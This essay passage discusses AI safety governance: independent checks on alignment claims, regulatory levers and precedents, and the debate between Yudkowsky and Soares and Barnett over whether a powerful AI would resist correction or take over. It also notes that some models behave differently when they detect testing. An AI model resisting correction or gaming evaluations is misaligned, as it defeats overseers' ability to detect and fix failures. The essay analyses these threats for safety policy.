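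In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that nine discussed their limitations and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. None cited an independent check of its main claim. The sample is tiny, and Navaie coded it alone. There is rarely time for anyone to replicate a new paper's results before it is published, so the lack of independent checks probably exaggerates the problem, though researchers could have arranged an outside audit before publishing.

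Navaie doesn't expect laboratories to adopt the code voluntarily, because a laboratory that paid for hostile checks would fall behind rivals that didn't. Conferences could instead reject papers that don't comply. Funders could reserve 5–10% of their safety budgets for attempts to refute prominent claims, and regulators could write similar requirements into standards and purchasing rules.

Trial registration suggests that the first route can work if conferences actually reject papers that don't comply. But a company that pays for its own research and publishes it on its own website can ignore both conferences and funders. OpenAI published its GPT-4 report that way. Paying outsiders to attack companies' claims looks more practical because it doesn't need the companies' consent, but outsiders without access to a model's internals can check only some claims.

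### Which conditions hold in late 2026?

AI has had visible incidents, but apparently none bad enough to prompt serious self-regulation. Victor writes that hardly a week passes without new evidence that AI systems might spin out of control, yet doubts that any incident so far will have that effect. Hassan Shahidi, head of the Flight Safety Foundation, advises in The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*, "Do not wait for a catastrophe to build the safety architecture."

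A few companies control most of the market for the most capable AI models, and two countries dominate. But in such a small field, one refusal can be enough to block an agreement, as Joliot's was in 1939. The Straits Times reports that in September President Trump rejected calls to slow down, arguing that China might overtake the United States, while China warned against "fearmongering". The two countries' presidents met later that month, and the United States then announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). Victor warns that waiting will make agreement harder, because more companies will reach the frontier.

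Conferences and funders act as gatekeepers for academic researchers, but the leading AI companies don't depend on either. Large customers and governments could refuse to buy untested systems, but they would have to be stricter than the buyers who waived the Orange Book's requirements. The auditors due by December 31 under the White House accord will be able to criticize a company, but it isn't clear that they will be able to stop it from doing anything.

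The threat of regulation is probably stronger than it was when Victor wrote. The voluntary accord now has deadlines, and some safety commitments are becoming law in a few places. But no regulator has yet acted as severely against an AI company as the NRC did against Peach Bottom's owner.

There are measurable targets for conduct, such as hiring an auditor or letting another team attack a result, but not for alignment itself. Alan Tan, an aviation law professor at the National University of Singapore, told The Straits Times that nobody disputes the need for aircraft safety, but there is little agreement on how far to prioritize safety in AI.

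Some safety norms are much harder for companies to follow than others. Reporting an incident takes little effort, while delaying a new model can lose a company its lead. Dennis Yap, who runs the Singaporean start-up AI Seer, suggested putting the heaviest duties on the largest companies, just as the rules for a radio-controlled plane are lighter than those for an Airbus A380. That would protect small companies, but it is the large ones that are racing each other, and they don't yet face anything like the certification that makes aircraft manufacturers accept expensive rules.

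### Would there be a second chance?

Engineers made boilers, airliners and reactors safer partly by learning from accidents. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that this won't work for superintelligent AI. They divide AI's development into two periods, in a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote. At first, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction. Later, it would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their methods only in the first period, but the methods have to work on the first try in the second. Yudkowsky and Soares think slower progress wouldn't help much, because attempts to control AI would still fail once it became powerful enough.

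Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp division. Microsoft, for example, is hard to shut down but can't take over the world. They expect AI to pass through a similar middle stage, in which people can notice problems and correct them. They also object that the theory makes no testable predictions about today's models. They compare accepting it to believing, without specific evidence, that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone.

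The middle stage helps only if dangerous failures show up during it. Some models can recognize when someone is testing them, so the comparison would be closer if the coworker baked differently on days when someone checked the cookies. But Yudkowsky and Soares's argument holds only if the worst failures stay hidden, or resist correction, through every earlier stage. The incidents Victor describes suggest that at least some failures appear while people can still recover from them.

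If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that we wouldn't survive a serious mistake with AI, incident reporting and peer inspection can't be the main defense, because both rely on learning from mistakes. Better precedents would be cases where researchers agreed on limits before anyone was hurt, such as Asilomar and mirror life. But biologists gave up little by agreeing not to make mirror bacteria, whereas AI companies would have to hold back their main product.
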